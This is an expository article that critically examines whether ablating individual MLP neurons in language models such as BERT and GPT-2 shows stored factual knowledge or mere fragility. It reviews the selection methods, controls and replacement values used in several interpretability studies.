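# Does ablating a neuron measure a language model's knowledge or its fragility?

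## Neurons, facts and ablation: what is being claimed

Ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher switches the part off, reruns the network on the same input and measures how the output changes. Neuroscientists reason similarly from brain lesions. The method suits language models well because anyone with a model's weights can alter one unit and leave everything else alone.

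Suppose a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" and gives that word a probability of 60%. A researcher sets one neuron to zero, and the probability falls to 40%. These figures are invented, but the experiment is a common one. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reports that setting a few selected neurons to zero in the language model BERT reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. The drop alone does not establish that the neuron held the fact, although it may have. Understanding why requires knowing what a neuron is and what switching it off does to the rest of the model.

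### From a prompt to "Dublin"

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an older family of models used in many of these studies, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). Each token position then has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block reads the residual stream and adds something to it. A later block can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding the opposite.

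Each block has two parts. Attention heads move information from one position to another, which is how something about "Ireland" can reach the last position, where the model has to produce the next word. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes every position separately, and the neurons are here. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write its output for a residual-stream vector $x$ as

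$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Each row of the first matrix, $W_{in}$, belongs to one neuron. The layer multiplies that row by $x$, adds a constant, and passes the result through $\sigma$, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number that changes with the input. The second matrix, $W_{out}$, holds one fixed vector for each neuron, its output vector. If $n_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its output vector, the layer's output is just a sum:

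$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = n_1w_1 + n_2w_2 + \dots + b_{out}$$

So a neuron contributes its activation times its output vector. The input determines how much of that vector the neuron adds, but doesn't change the vector's direction. If a researcher replaces $n_i$ with another number $a$, the residual stream at that position shifts by exactly $(a - n_i)\,w_i$. Every later layer computes from the shifted vector, and the ablation affects the answer only through this shift.

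After the last block the model rescales the final vector to a standard size, a step called layer normalization. It then compares the result with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{Dublin}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{Dublin}}}}{\sum_t e^{s_t}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so ablating a neuron can make "Dublin" less probable by lowering its score, raising the score of "Cork", or moving all the scores closer together.

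BERT fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence, while GPT-2 continues the text from left to right. They are otherwise built from the same parts.

### Why anyone expected to find facts in neurons

The sum above looks like a memory look-up. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls each row of the first matrix a key and each output vector a value. The key responds when the input matches some pattern, and the layer then adds the value to the stream.

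As arithmetic, this description fits any MLP layer of this form, even one with random weights. The empirical evidence comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied a trained model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that most activated each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text about television shows. Geva and colleagues then turned each output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the next token in the text that most activated the key. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

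This is good evidence that neurons link patterns in text to likely next words, but not that any neuron stores a fact such as the capital of Ireland. The same study also gives a reason to doubt that neurons work alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in that layer.

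Dai and colleagues moved from patterns to facts, hypothesizing that MLP layers store factual knowledge and that particular "knowledge neurons" express it. The idea is still current. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites this line of work as strong empirical evidence that models store facts in MLP layers, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. But Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, call the thesis an oversimplification at best. They argue that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which can be complex and interpretable without amounting to knowledge. Even if MLP layers do store facts, individual neurons may not, since a layer could spread one fact over thousands of them.

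### What counts as a fact, and what counts as ablation

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The usual test is to write a sentence that expresses the fact, leave out the object and see what the model puts there. Dai and colleagues follow the convention that a model knows a fact if it predicts the correct object. This is a narrow definition of knowing, because a model might correctly complete "The capital of Ireland is" but fail when the sentence is worded differently.

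For ablation, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a general form. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $\mathcal{A}$ the component under study and $\mathcal{P}$ a measure of performance. Then the effect of the ablation is

$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}) - \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}$ is the same model, except that $\mathcal{A}$ takes a replacement value instead of the value it computed. The component can be a whole layer, an attention head or one neuron. The replacement value can be zero, an average, a value from another input or a fitted constant. For a complete removal, Li and Janson require that it hold no information about the current input. In the Dublin case, $\mathcal{A}$ is one neuron, the replacement value is zero and $\mathcal{P}$ is the probability of "Dublin".

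The model cannot run without some value in the neuron's place, and later layers process zero like any other value.

### Four explanations of the drop

The neuron may have supplied the fact. If so, its input weights respond to the combination of "Ireland" and "capital", and its output vector pushes the residual stream towards "Dublin". Something close to this seems to happen in some models. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place across many prompts. They found one for Barack Obama in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons they tested, one for each entity, 131 showed an effect of this kind. But multiplying by −3 reverses and triples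 a neuron's contribution, which is harsher than removing it. The Obama neuron also affects many facts about him, so it looks more like a point of access to them than a store for any one. The effects were also weaker in the other six models.

Another possibility is that the model is fragile at that place, meaning that it tends to fail when disturbed there, whatever information was present. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set three units to zero in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France fell to 0.000005. (They call these units neurons, but apply the word to far more than the intermediate MLP units meant here.) They had selected the units because zeroing them wrecked the model's predictions on ordinary text. Someone who tested only the Paris question could wrongly conclude that the units specifically store that fact.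 Even the broad damage does not prove fragility in the strict sense, since the units might do some job that all text depends on.

The third explanation is that the neuron does another job that the answer depends on. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports several such jobs. Some neurons raise or lower the scores of a whole class of tokens, such as years, and others control attention heads. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium makes a head in the next layer attend to the start of the text, where there is almost nothing to copy, which in effect turns the head off. If a neuron like that was stopping a head from copying a misleading word in the Dublin prompt, zeroing the neuron would let the head copy it.

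Other neurons set the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the final layer whose output vectors have almost no direct effect on any token's score. These neurons lengthen the residual stream, so that layer normalization shrinks everything else in it and the scores move closer together. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with the opposite effect, which makes the model more confident. If "Dublin" has a score of 4 and its only rival, "Cork", has a score of 1, the probability of "Dublin" is 95%. If removing this neuron halved both scores, the probability would fall to 82%, but the model would still rank "Dublin" first by a wide margin.

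Finally, the replacement value may itself have disrupted the computation in later layers. Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm caused by the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 2 on English text and near zero only on French text. Setting it to zero in an English prompt then removes information and also gives later layers a false signal that the text is French. The replacement value may also combine with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results.

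These explanations can all be partly true of the same 20-point drop. They do make different predictions, though:

| Explanation | Other facts | Other wordings of the same fact | Other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron supplied the fact | Mostly survive | Suffer too | An unrelated disturbance of the same size does much less harm; changing the replacement value makes little difference |
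| The model is fragile there | Suffer, along with ordinary text | Suffer too | An unrelated disturbance of the same size does about as much harm |
| The neuron does another job | Suffer if they need the same job | Suffer only if they need the same job | An unrelated disturbance of the same size does less harm |
| The replacement value misled later layers | Suffer where the value is unusual for that input | Vary for the same reason | A better-chosen replacement value does much less harm |

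The column on other wordings is less useful than it looks. If the harm appears with one wording and vanishes with the next, that counts against the idea that the neuron supplied the fact. But fragility would also cause harm that persists across wordings, so this test needs to be paired with a check on unrelated text. Comparing the ablation with an unrelated disturbance is a good way to expose fragility, but it cannot distinguish a neuron that supplies "Dublin" from one that raises the scores of all city names. To tell those apart, a researcher has to test other capitals, other facts about Ireland, and other questions with "Dublin" as the answer.

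### Influencing, carrying and storing

"This neuron encodes the capital of Ireland" can mean that the neuron influences the answer, that its activation carries information about the fact, or that its weights store the fact. People confuse these meanings, although each needs different evidence.

Influence is the easiest to establish. A neuron influences the answer if changing its activation, with everything else upstream held constant, changes the probability of "Dublin". Ablation tests for influence directly, and all four explanations above are compatible with it.

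Carrying information is a matter of correlation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

Here $R$ is the internal state, $z$ is the feature of interest, and $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. A neuron's activation carries information about a topic, such as Ireland's capital, if learning that a text concerns that topic reduces the uncertainty about the activation. This condition is easy to meet. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

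Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on every input. It carries no information, yet setting it to zero shifts the residual stream and could easily lower the probability of "Dublin". Evidence for the other direction comes from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), which ranked neurons by how much information they carry about grammatical attributes such as number and tense. (A "neuron" there is one coordinate of a word's vector, not an MLP unit.) The rankings that worked best for reading an attribute off the vector were not the best at finding neurons that changed the model's predictions when altered, though the two sets of neurons overlapped.

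A neuron can meet both conditions, carrying information and having an effect, even when the information plays no part in the effect. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto used to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets, but that information doesn't help it absorb the milk. Yetman therefore requires more than causal relevance for a state to count as a representation. The system must also be able to use the information, and using it must support reliable behavior that concerns the feature in question. Millière and Buckner add that an intervention's effects should not be explainable merely by the model being pushed outside its training conditions, which rules out fragility and spoofing.

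The claim that a neuron stores a fact is about its weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its activation lasts for a single run. The weights store the fact only if they map Ireland and "capital" to Dublin. If an earlier layer has already written "Dublin" into the residual stream, a later neuron might only amplify it. That neuron's activation would carry information about the answer, and ablating the neuron would lower the answer's probability, but the fact would be stored elsewhere.

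In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small works much like this, adjusting signals that attention has already delivered. He applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts and found many of the same neurons near the top in almost all of them, which would be surprising if each fact had its own neurons. Setting the 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. He also added up the contributions of the layer's roughly 3,040 less interpretable neurons on 160 factual prompts, to see whether they could produce the answer by themselves. The right token reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. "Second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France. Balogh concludes that the attribution method "conflates influence with storage". The case is fairly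 strong for that layer, but his results give little evidence about earlier layers, where GPT-2 may well store facts. He also leaves open whether the same holds for BERT, the model in which Dai and colleagues found their neurons.

A neuron can also help store a fact without having much influence on whether the model recalls it. Millière and Buckner point out that networks often spread a concept over many neurons, each of which helps represent several concepts. If a fact is stored this way, removing any one of its neurons could leave the model able to recall it but slightly impair recall of several unrelated facts.

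## Choosing candidate neurons without building in the answer

BERT-base, the model in which Dai and colleagues found their knowledge neurons, has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. To ablate the neurons behind one fact, a researcher first has to pick a handful of them, usually by scoring every neuron and keeping the top few. But some scores already measure the effect of ablation, so ablating the neurons they select is almost certain to show an effect.

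### How Dai and colleagues chose their neurons

Dai and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several sentence templates for each relation, such as "X is a member of Y" and "X belongs to the organization of Y". After dropping the relations with fewer than four templates, they had 34 relations and 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings for each fact. They scored only the neurons at the blank that BERT had to fill in.

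The score uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. At a single point it can mislead. A neuron may have pushed the probability so high that a little more activation makes no difference, and its gradient is then near zero even though removing it would do a lot of damage. Integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues adapted, averages the gradient over the whole range from zero up to the neuron's actual activation. Let $n$ be that activation, and let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has activation $a$ instead. The score is

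$$\mathrm{score} = n\int_0^1 P'(\alpha n)\,d\alpha$$

They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" first selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score for each prompt. For each fact, it then kept only the neurons selected in a minimum share of the prompts that worded the fact differently. This share started at 70%. For each relation, the paper raised or lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons left.

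The second filter assumes that a neuron that expresses the fact should score well on every paraphrase, while one that responds to syntax or a particular word should drop out as the wording changes. This can rule out neurons that depend on wording, but not many others. Every paraphrase of the Dublin prompt has a capital city as its answer, so a neuron that raises the scores of all capitals would still pass.

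### What zeroing and doubling did

For comparison, Dai and colleagues also chose neurons simply by how active they were, and put them through the same filters.

| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
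| Change in the answer's probability, neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a 29% drop would lower a probability of 60% to about 43%. Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers. An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, got broadly similar results with a slightly different version of BERT, though zeroing the neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more.

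The thresholds were tuned to produce about four neurons per fact, so that figure is not a discovery about BERT. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so these aren't neurons that every fact needs. But two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of their roughly four neurons on average, as one would expect if some of the neurons relate to capital cities in general and not to Dublin.

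### Why the zeroing test could hardly fail

Averaging the gradient from zero to $n$ and multiplying by $n$ adds up all the small changes in probability along the way. They must sum to the total change. Substituting $a = \alpha n$ gives

$$n\int_0^1 P'(\alpha n)\,d\alpha = \int_0^n P'(a)\,da = P(n) - P(0)$$

The right-hand side is the answer's probability with the neuron intact minus its probability with the neuron set to zero, which is the drop a researcher sees when the neuron is ablated.

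Take the Dublin neuron again, with an activation of 2, and suppose that $P(a) = 0.40 + 0.05a^2$. The probability is 0.60 with the neuron intact and 0.40 with it at zero. The gradient is $0.1a$, which averages 0.1 over the range, so the score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.20, the same as the drop. (The 20-point approximation gives 0.21.)

Dai and colleagues don't mention setting any prompts aside for the zeroing test. If they used the same prompts for selection and testing, they picked the neurons whose removal lowered the probability most and then measured that same drop. The drop is real and shows that the neurons influence the answer, but it adds almost nothing to what the selection had already established. The comparison with highly active neurons doesn't help much either, because nobody had picked those for their effect on the answer.

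Selecting the neurons that help most on a prompt can produce a large contrast with random neurons by chance alone. Suppose no neuron in BERT has any special connection with Dublin. Each of the 36,864 has a small accidental effect on that one prompt, as often helpful as harmful, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the effects follow a normal distribution and add up, zeroing the four most helpful neurons would lower the answer's probability by about 8 points, while zeroing four random neurons would on average do nothing. On a new prompt, where the accidental effects are different, zeroing the chosen four would on average do nothing either. The wording filter gives Dai and colleagues some protection here, since a purely accidental effect would seldom recur on most of nine wordings, but the zeroing itself gives none.

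Doubling a neuron's activation takes it outside the range the formula covers, which is zero to $n$, but this adds little independent evidence if the answer's probability changes in a straight line, because doubling then adds as much as zeroing takes away. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in seven models and found that the probability usually did change in nearly a straight line. This was true of 92% of the neurons they sampled in BERT-base, for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. The 31% rise from doubling and the 29% fall from zeroing roughly fit this pattern.

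### What changes if the code scales a whole layer

The identity holds for the formula Dai and colleagues print, which changes one neuron and holds the others fixed. Their code probably does something faster. They report an average of 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. Scoring every neuron separately would take 36,864 × 20 × 9 gradient calculations, or about 6.6 million, which is half a million a second. That isn't plausible on the graphics processors they used. If the code scales all the neurons in a layer together, one calculation yields a gradient for each of them, and the total falls to 2,160 calculations. This is an inference from the running time, but it is hard to see how else they could have done it.

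In that case the identity holds only for the layer's total:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{score}_i = P(\text{layer intact}) - P(\text{whole layer at zero})$$

When neurons are scaled together, a single neuron's score can differ from the effect of ablating it. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and the probability is $0.20 + 0.40ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are their activations. Zeroing either one lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 0.40. Scaling them together gives each a score of 0.20, because each neuron's gradient shrinks as the other's activation does. If each neuron can instead compensate for the loss of the other, the scores overstate the effect of ablating one neuron. Both scores are positive, although zeroing either neuron alone may do nothing.

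The test is therefore less circular than the printed formula implies, and how much less depends on how strongly neurons in a layer interact. Zhao and colleagues compared integrated-gradients scores with the slopes they had measured by shifting one neuron at a time. The correlation was 0.74 in BERT-base, 0.54 in Llama2-7B and 0.29 in a Qwen model. These figures are only a rough guide, because a slope isn't the same as the effect of zeroing. They suggest that the score is a noisy measure of the ablation effect in BERT and a poor one in some newer models. Zeroing is a more informative test in those newer models, because the chosen neurons could more easily fail it.

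### The tests that could have failed

Some of the study's other results do not follow from how the neurons were picked. For each fact, Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect up to ten web texts that contained both the subject and the object, and blanked out the object. Their knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts. The average was 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out, and −0.018 on random prompts. The neurons chosen by activation had similar averages on all three, between 2.2 and 2.5.

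This is new text and a different measurement, so it is decent evidence that the neurons carry information related to the fact. It is less clear how closely related that information is, because a random blank seldom calls for a city, and a neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a city would also pass this test. The sentences Dai and colleagues list for Dublin are a better comparison, because all of them mention Ireland and have Dublin as the missing word. The Dublin neurons averaged 6.36 on a sentence about "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one about an iconic destination, so they evidently don't respond to Dublin alone. They could be responding to the word "capital", and a few sentences about Paris would have shown whether they were.

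The effect on other relations also avoids the circularity, because it was not used to select the neurons. Dai and colleagues erased a relation by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Erasing place of birth raised perplexity by 107% on that relation and by 1% on the others. The increases were 141% and 10% for work location, and 37% and 4% for country of citizenship.

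That is good selectivity, but it applies to relations and not to single facts. The test also had no random-neuron control, and erasing any 20 of the 36,864 neurons might leave the other relations intact. In two of the four cases there was little knowledge to erase, because BERT's perplexity before the operation was already 1,450 on place of birth and 2,279 on occupation.

The study used random neurons as a control only in its test of updating facts. For ten facts from each relation, Dai and colleagues tried to replace the old answer with a new one of the same type. They altered the output vectors of each fact's knowledge neurons by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. When they altered the same number of random neurons instead, the figures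 were 4.7% and 0%.

This contrast may reflect how active the neurons were, because each neuron adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If a knowledge neuron has an activation of 3, the edit adds 24 times the new answer's vector. If a random neuron has an activation of 0.05, the same edit adds only 0.4 times that vector. The test shows that the knowledge neurons were active on the prompt, and a model editor can use that activity whether or not the neurons ever held the old fact. Neurons chosen for high activation would have been a fairer control. Dai and colleagues already had such a set but report no editing results for it.

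### Holding out prompts and matching the controls

The obvious remedy is to choose neurons using some prompts and ablate them on others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this to find the neurons in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and "The parent" to "is". For each type of sentence, they scored neurons on 300 such pairs and tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 others.

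Their test also replaced activations with different values than their selection did. To select neurons, they used integrated gradients measured from the neuron's activation on the other sentence of the pair instead of from zero. By the same calculus, the score for one neuron equals the effect of swapping in that other activation. In the test, they set activations to their mean over a dataset. About 200 neurons were enough when chosen with RelP, a newer scoring method that takes gradients through a simplified copy of the model. Keeping those neurons and ablating the rest preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it.

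Even so, the 40 test pairs came from the same templates as the 300, so a neuron that matters only for sentences of that shape would still pass the test. For facts, a stricter test would hold out whole templates. Researchers could, for example, choose the Dublin neurons using six wordings and ablate them on three that differ in structure. Three prompts would reveal little about one fact, but the average over thousands of facts would be reliable.

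Researchers should also fix the number of neurons before they see the results. Otherwise they could compare the results for four neurons and forty, and choose the more impressive contrast. Dai and colleagues tuned their thresholds to reach a target count, not a large effect. That is a milder fault, but it leaves the count with no meaning of its own. The example script in the *knowledge neurons* replication uses different thresholds, 30% and 50%. There may be no natural cut-off. When Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their slopes, the running total kept growing until it included every neuron. Instead of fixing one number, researchers can report the effect for a range of neuron counts, as Arora and colleagues do.

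Random neurons are a weak control unless they resemble the chosen ones. Zeroing neuron $i$ shifts the residual stream by a distance of

$$|n_i|\,\lVert w_i\rVert$$

where $\lVert w_i\rVert$ is the length of the output vector. If the chosen neuron has an activation of 3 and a random one has 0.1, and their output vectors are equally long, then zeroing the chosen neuron disturbs the model 30 times as much. Its greater effect could be due to that alone. So each control neuron should come from the same layer as the neuron it stands in for, and match it in activation size and output-vector length on the prompt in question. Matching only the number of neurons leaves all of this uncontrolled.

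The average over random neurons can mislead too. Zhao and colleagues found that in all seven models, raising a neuron's activation made the right answer more likely about half the time and less likely the other half. A set of random neurons can therefore have an average effect near zero even when many of them have sizeable effects in opposite directions. It is more useful to draw many matched sets and report how many did as much harm as the chosen set. Matched neurons also have functions of their own, so they can't replace a size-matched null, which is a disturbance unrelated to anything the component computed.

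### Which scores predict the damage

In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) compared eight alternatives to integrated gradients for ranking neurons. They used 1,350 questions for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, with answers that were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. The correct answer to each question was already among the model's top ten predictions. For each question they took the ten highest-ranked MLP neurons, zeroed their parameters and reran the model.

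Their own score asks how much the neuron would help if the model had to answer immediately. If $x$ is the residual stream to which the MLP layer is about to add its output, the score for neuron $i$ is

$$\log p(\text{answer}\mid x + n_iw_i) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid x)$$

with both probabilities read straight off the vector, as though no more layers followed. Some of the other scores use the answer's rank when the neuron's output vector is turned into a ranking of the vocabulary.

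| How the ten neurons were chosen | Answer's probability, GPT-2 Large | Answer's probability, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation size, weighted by the answer's rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Output-vector length | 7.1% | 21.3% |
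| Activation size × output-vector length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

This comparison is also partly circular. Yu and Ananiadou judge each score by how much damage results from ablating the neurons it selects, and the score that comes closest to measuring that damage ranks best. That result wasn't guaranteed, because the score ignores all the later layers, while the effects of ablation pass through them. The table is good evidence that the score predicts ablation effects, but it provides little evidence about whether the neurons store the answers.

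The bottom two rows are the most useful for the question of fragility. Activation size times output-vector length equals the distance that zeroing a neuron shifts the residual stream. The neurons that rank highest on this measure cause the largest disturbances, yet removing ten of them made the right answer slightly more likely. So a large disturbance isn't enough to destroy an answer in these models, and the damage from the top-scoring neurons must depend at least partly on what they add to the residual stream. Some of the evidence in Dai and colleagues points the same way. Zeroing the neurons they chose by activation did almost nothing, even though those neurons were several times more active on web text than the knowledge neurons. Our comparison between the top-scoring neurons and those causing the largest disturbances would be better if both groups came from the same layers.

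Both of these controls are stronger than the random neurons used in the same studies. Yu and Ananiadou also ablated the top 100 MLP neurons together with 200 "attention neurons" (columns of the attention heads' output matrices). The answer's probability fell by more than 99% in both models, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 0.14%. But most of 300 randomly chosen neurons are probably inactive on any given prompt, so we can learn little from this comparison about how 300 equally large disturbances would affect the answer.

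Yu and Ananiadou did not test integrated gradients, and they say a comparison with gradient-based methods is still needed. Zhao and colleagues made part of that comparison in Llama2-7B. Yu and Ananiadou's score had a correlation of 0.65 with the slopes measured for single neurons, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients, and took a third as long to compute.

Some earlier studies trained a classifier to read a grammatical attribute off a word's vector, used it to rank the vector's coordinates, and then judged the ranking by how well the same classifier did with the top few. This is also circular, because one classifier both produces and judges the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov, who call these coordinates "neurons", studied such rankings in multilingual BERT, where each vector has 768 coordinates. When they paired classifiers with each other's rankings, they found cases where one classifier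 did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another did with its own, so the accuracy reflected the classifier more than the ranking.

Ablation did not support these rankings. In most cases the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before the model made more mistakes. In some cases, zeroing from the bottom of the ranking worked better than zeroing from the top. The errors were mostly common words or stray punctuation, rather than the right word in the wrong tense.

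The rankings gave a different result when Antverg and Belinkov moved the coordinates towards their average values for the opposite attribute, for example from masculine to feminine, instead of zeroing them. Moving 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 this way changed the gender and nothing else in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same 50 never did. The simplest ranking, which compares a coordinate's average value across the two genders, worked best for moving the values. So a ranking can fail an ablation test because it is bad, or because zeroing is a poor way to reveal what the units do.

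### Neurons that predict errors without causing them

Earlier researchers reported that less than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons predict when it will hallucinate, meaning that it will confidently give a false answer. They found these "hallucination neurons" with general-knowledge questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) separates selection from testing by checking whether the same neurons predict hallucinations in other subjects.

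They took 1,000 questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they recorded each neuron's activation multiplied by the length of its output vector. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from as few neurons as possible. They scored it by how often it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.783 on new questions from the same domain and 0.563 on the other domains.

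Classifiers did better on some pairs of domains, and those trained on science scored 0.722 on law. On other pairs they did worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgment, so the activity that went with wrong answers on code went with right answers on moral judgment. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that different kinds of knowledge fail through different neurons. They may be right, but their domains also differ in the form of the task. In one, the model classifies the sentiment of financial news, and in another it spots vulnerable code. The classifiers may have learned what a wrong answer looks like in one format.

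The researchers then zeroed the neurons in three of the models and tested each model on 200 held-out questions per domain. The rate of wrong answers in the neurons' own domain changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tripling the neurons' activations had no greater effect, and neither did intervening on random neurons. The researchers had picked these neurons because they predicted errors, and found that they had little influence on those errors. Other neurons may have compensated for the zeroed ones, so the result doesn't prove that the zeroed neurons play no part in the errors. If the researchers had instead picked neurons by their effect on the answers and tested them on the same questions, they would almost certainly have found an effect.

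The choice of neurons was not very stable either. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier from five random starting points, any two runs shared on average 47% of the neurons that either had picked. For two sets of 100 neurons, that is about 64 in common. They regard this moderate agreement as a sign of a genuine signal, and it is far more than chance would produce among hundreds of thousands of neurons. But with the same model and questions, about a third of the neurons on the list depended on the random seed.

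## Choosing what to put in the neuron's place

A researcher who ablates neurons has to decide what activation to give them instead of their own. Most of the studies described so far used zero. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a model's components. For the same neuron and prompt, one replacement can stop the model from giving the answer while another leaves the answer unchanged.

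### Six replacements

Let $n(x)$ be the neuron's activation on prompt $x$, and let $a$ be the value that replaces it. Several methods also need a reference set $D$ of prompts, from which they compute averages or draw samples.

| Replacement | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a = 0$ | Later layers respond to zero as if the neuron had nothing to add |
| Mean | $a = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[n(x')]$ | The average over the reference set is neutral |
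| Random input | $a = n(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | Values from unrelated prompts don't mislead later layers |
| Matched counterfactual | $a = n(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered version of $x$ | The alteration changes only the information under study |
| Added noise | $a = n(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | The noise hides the information and does no other damage |
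| Fitted constant | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x,a), \mathcal{M}(x))$ | The least harmful constant comes closest to having no neuron |

In the last row, $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ is the model's prediction with the neuron set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that prediction is from the intact model's prediction, $\mathcal{M}(x)$.

Zero would be a safe choice if the model had learned to treat a zero as a missing neuron. Dropout, a training method that sets random neurons to zero, teaches a model roughly this. But Li and Janson note that dropout also encourages a model to do the same job in several places, which makes the job harder to locate. Retraining a model with dropout would also produce a different model from the one the researcher wanted to understand.

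Mean ablation removes less than zeroing does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into its average over the reference set and the variation around that average. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation, so it doesn't change a neuron whose output is the same on every prompt. The mean is the least harmful constant to substitute if later layers respond linearly and the researcher measures harm by squared error, but later layers are usually far from linear. The mean may also be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 5 on half of all prompts and at 0 on the rest has a mean of 2.5.

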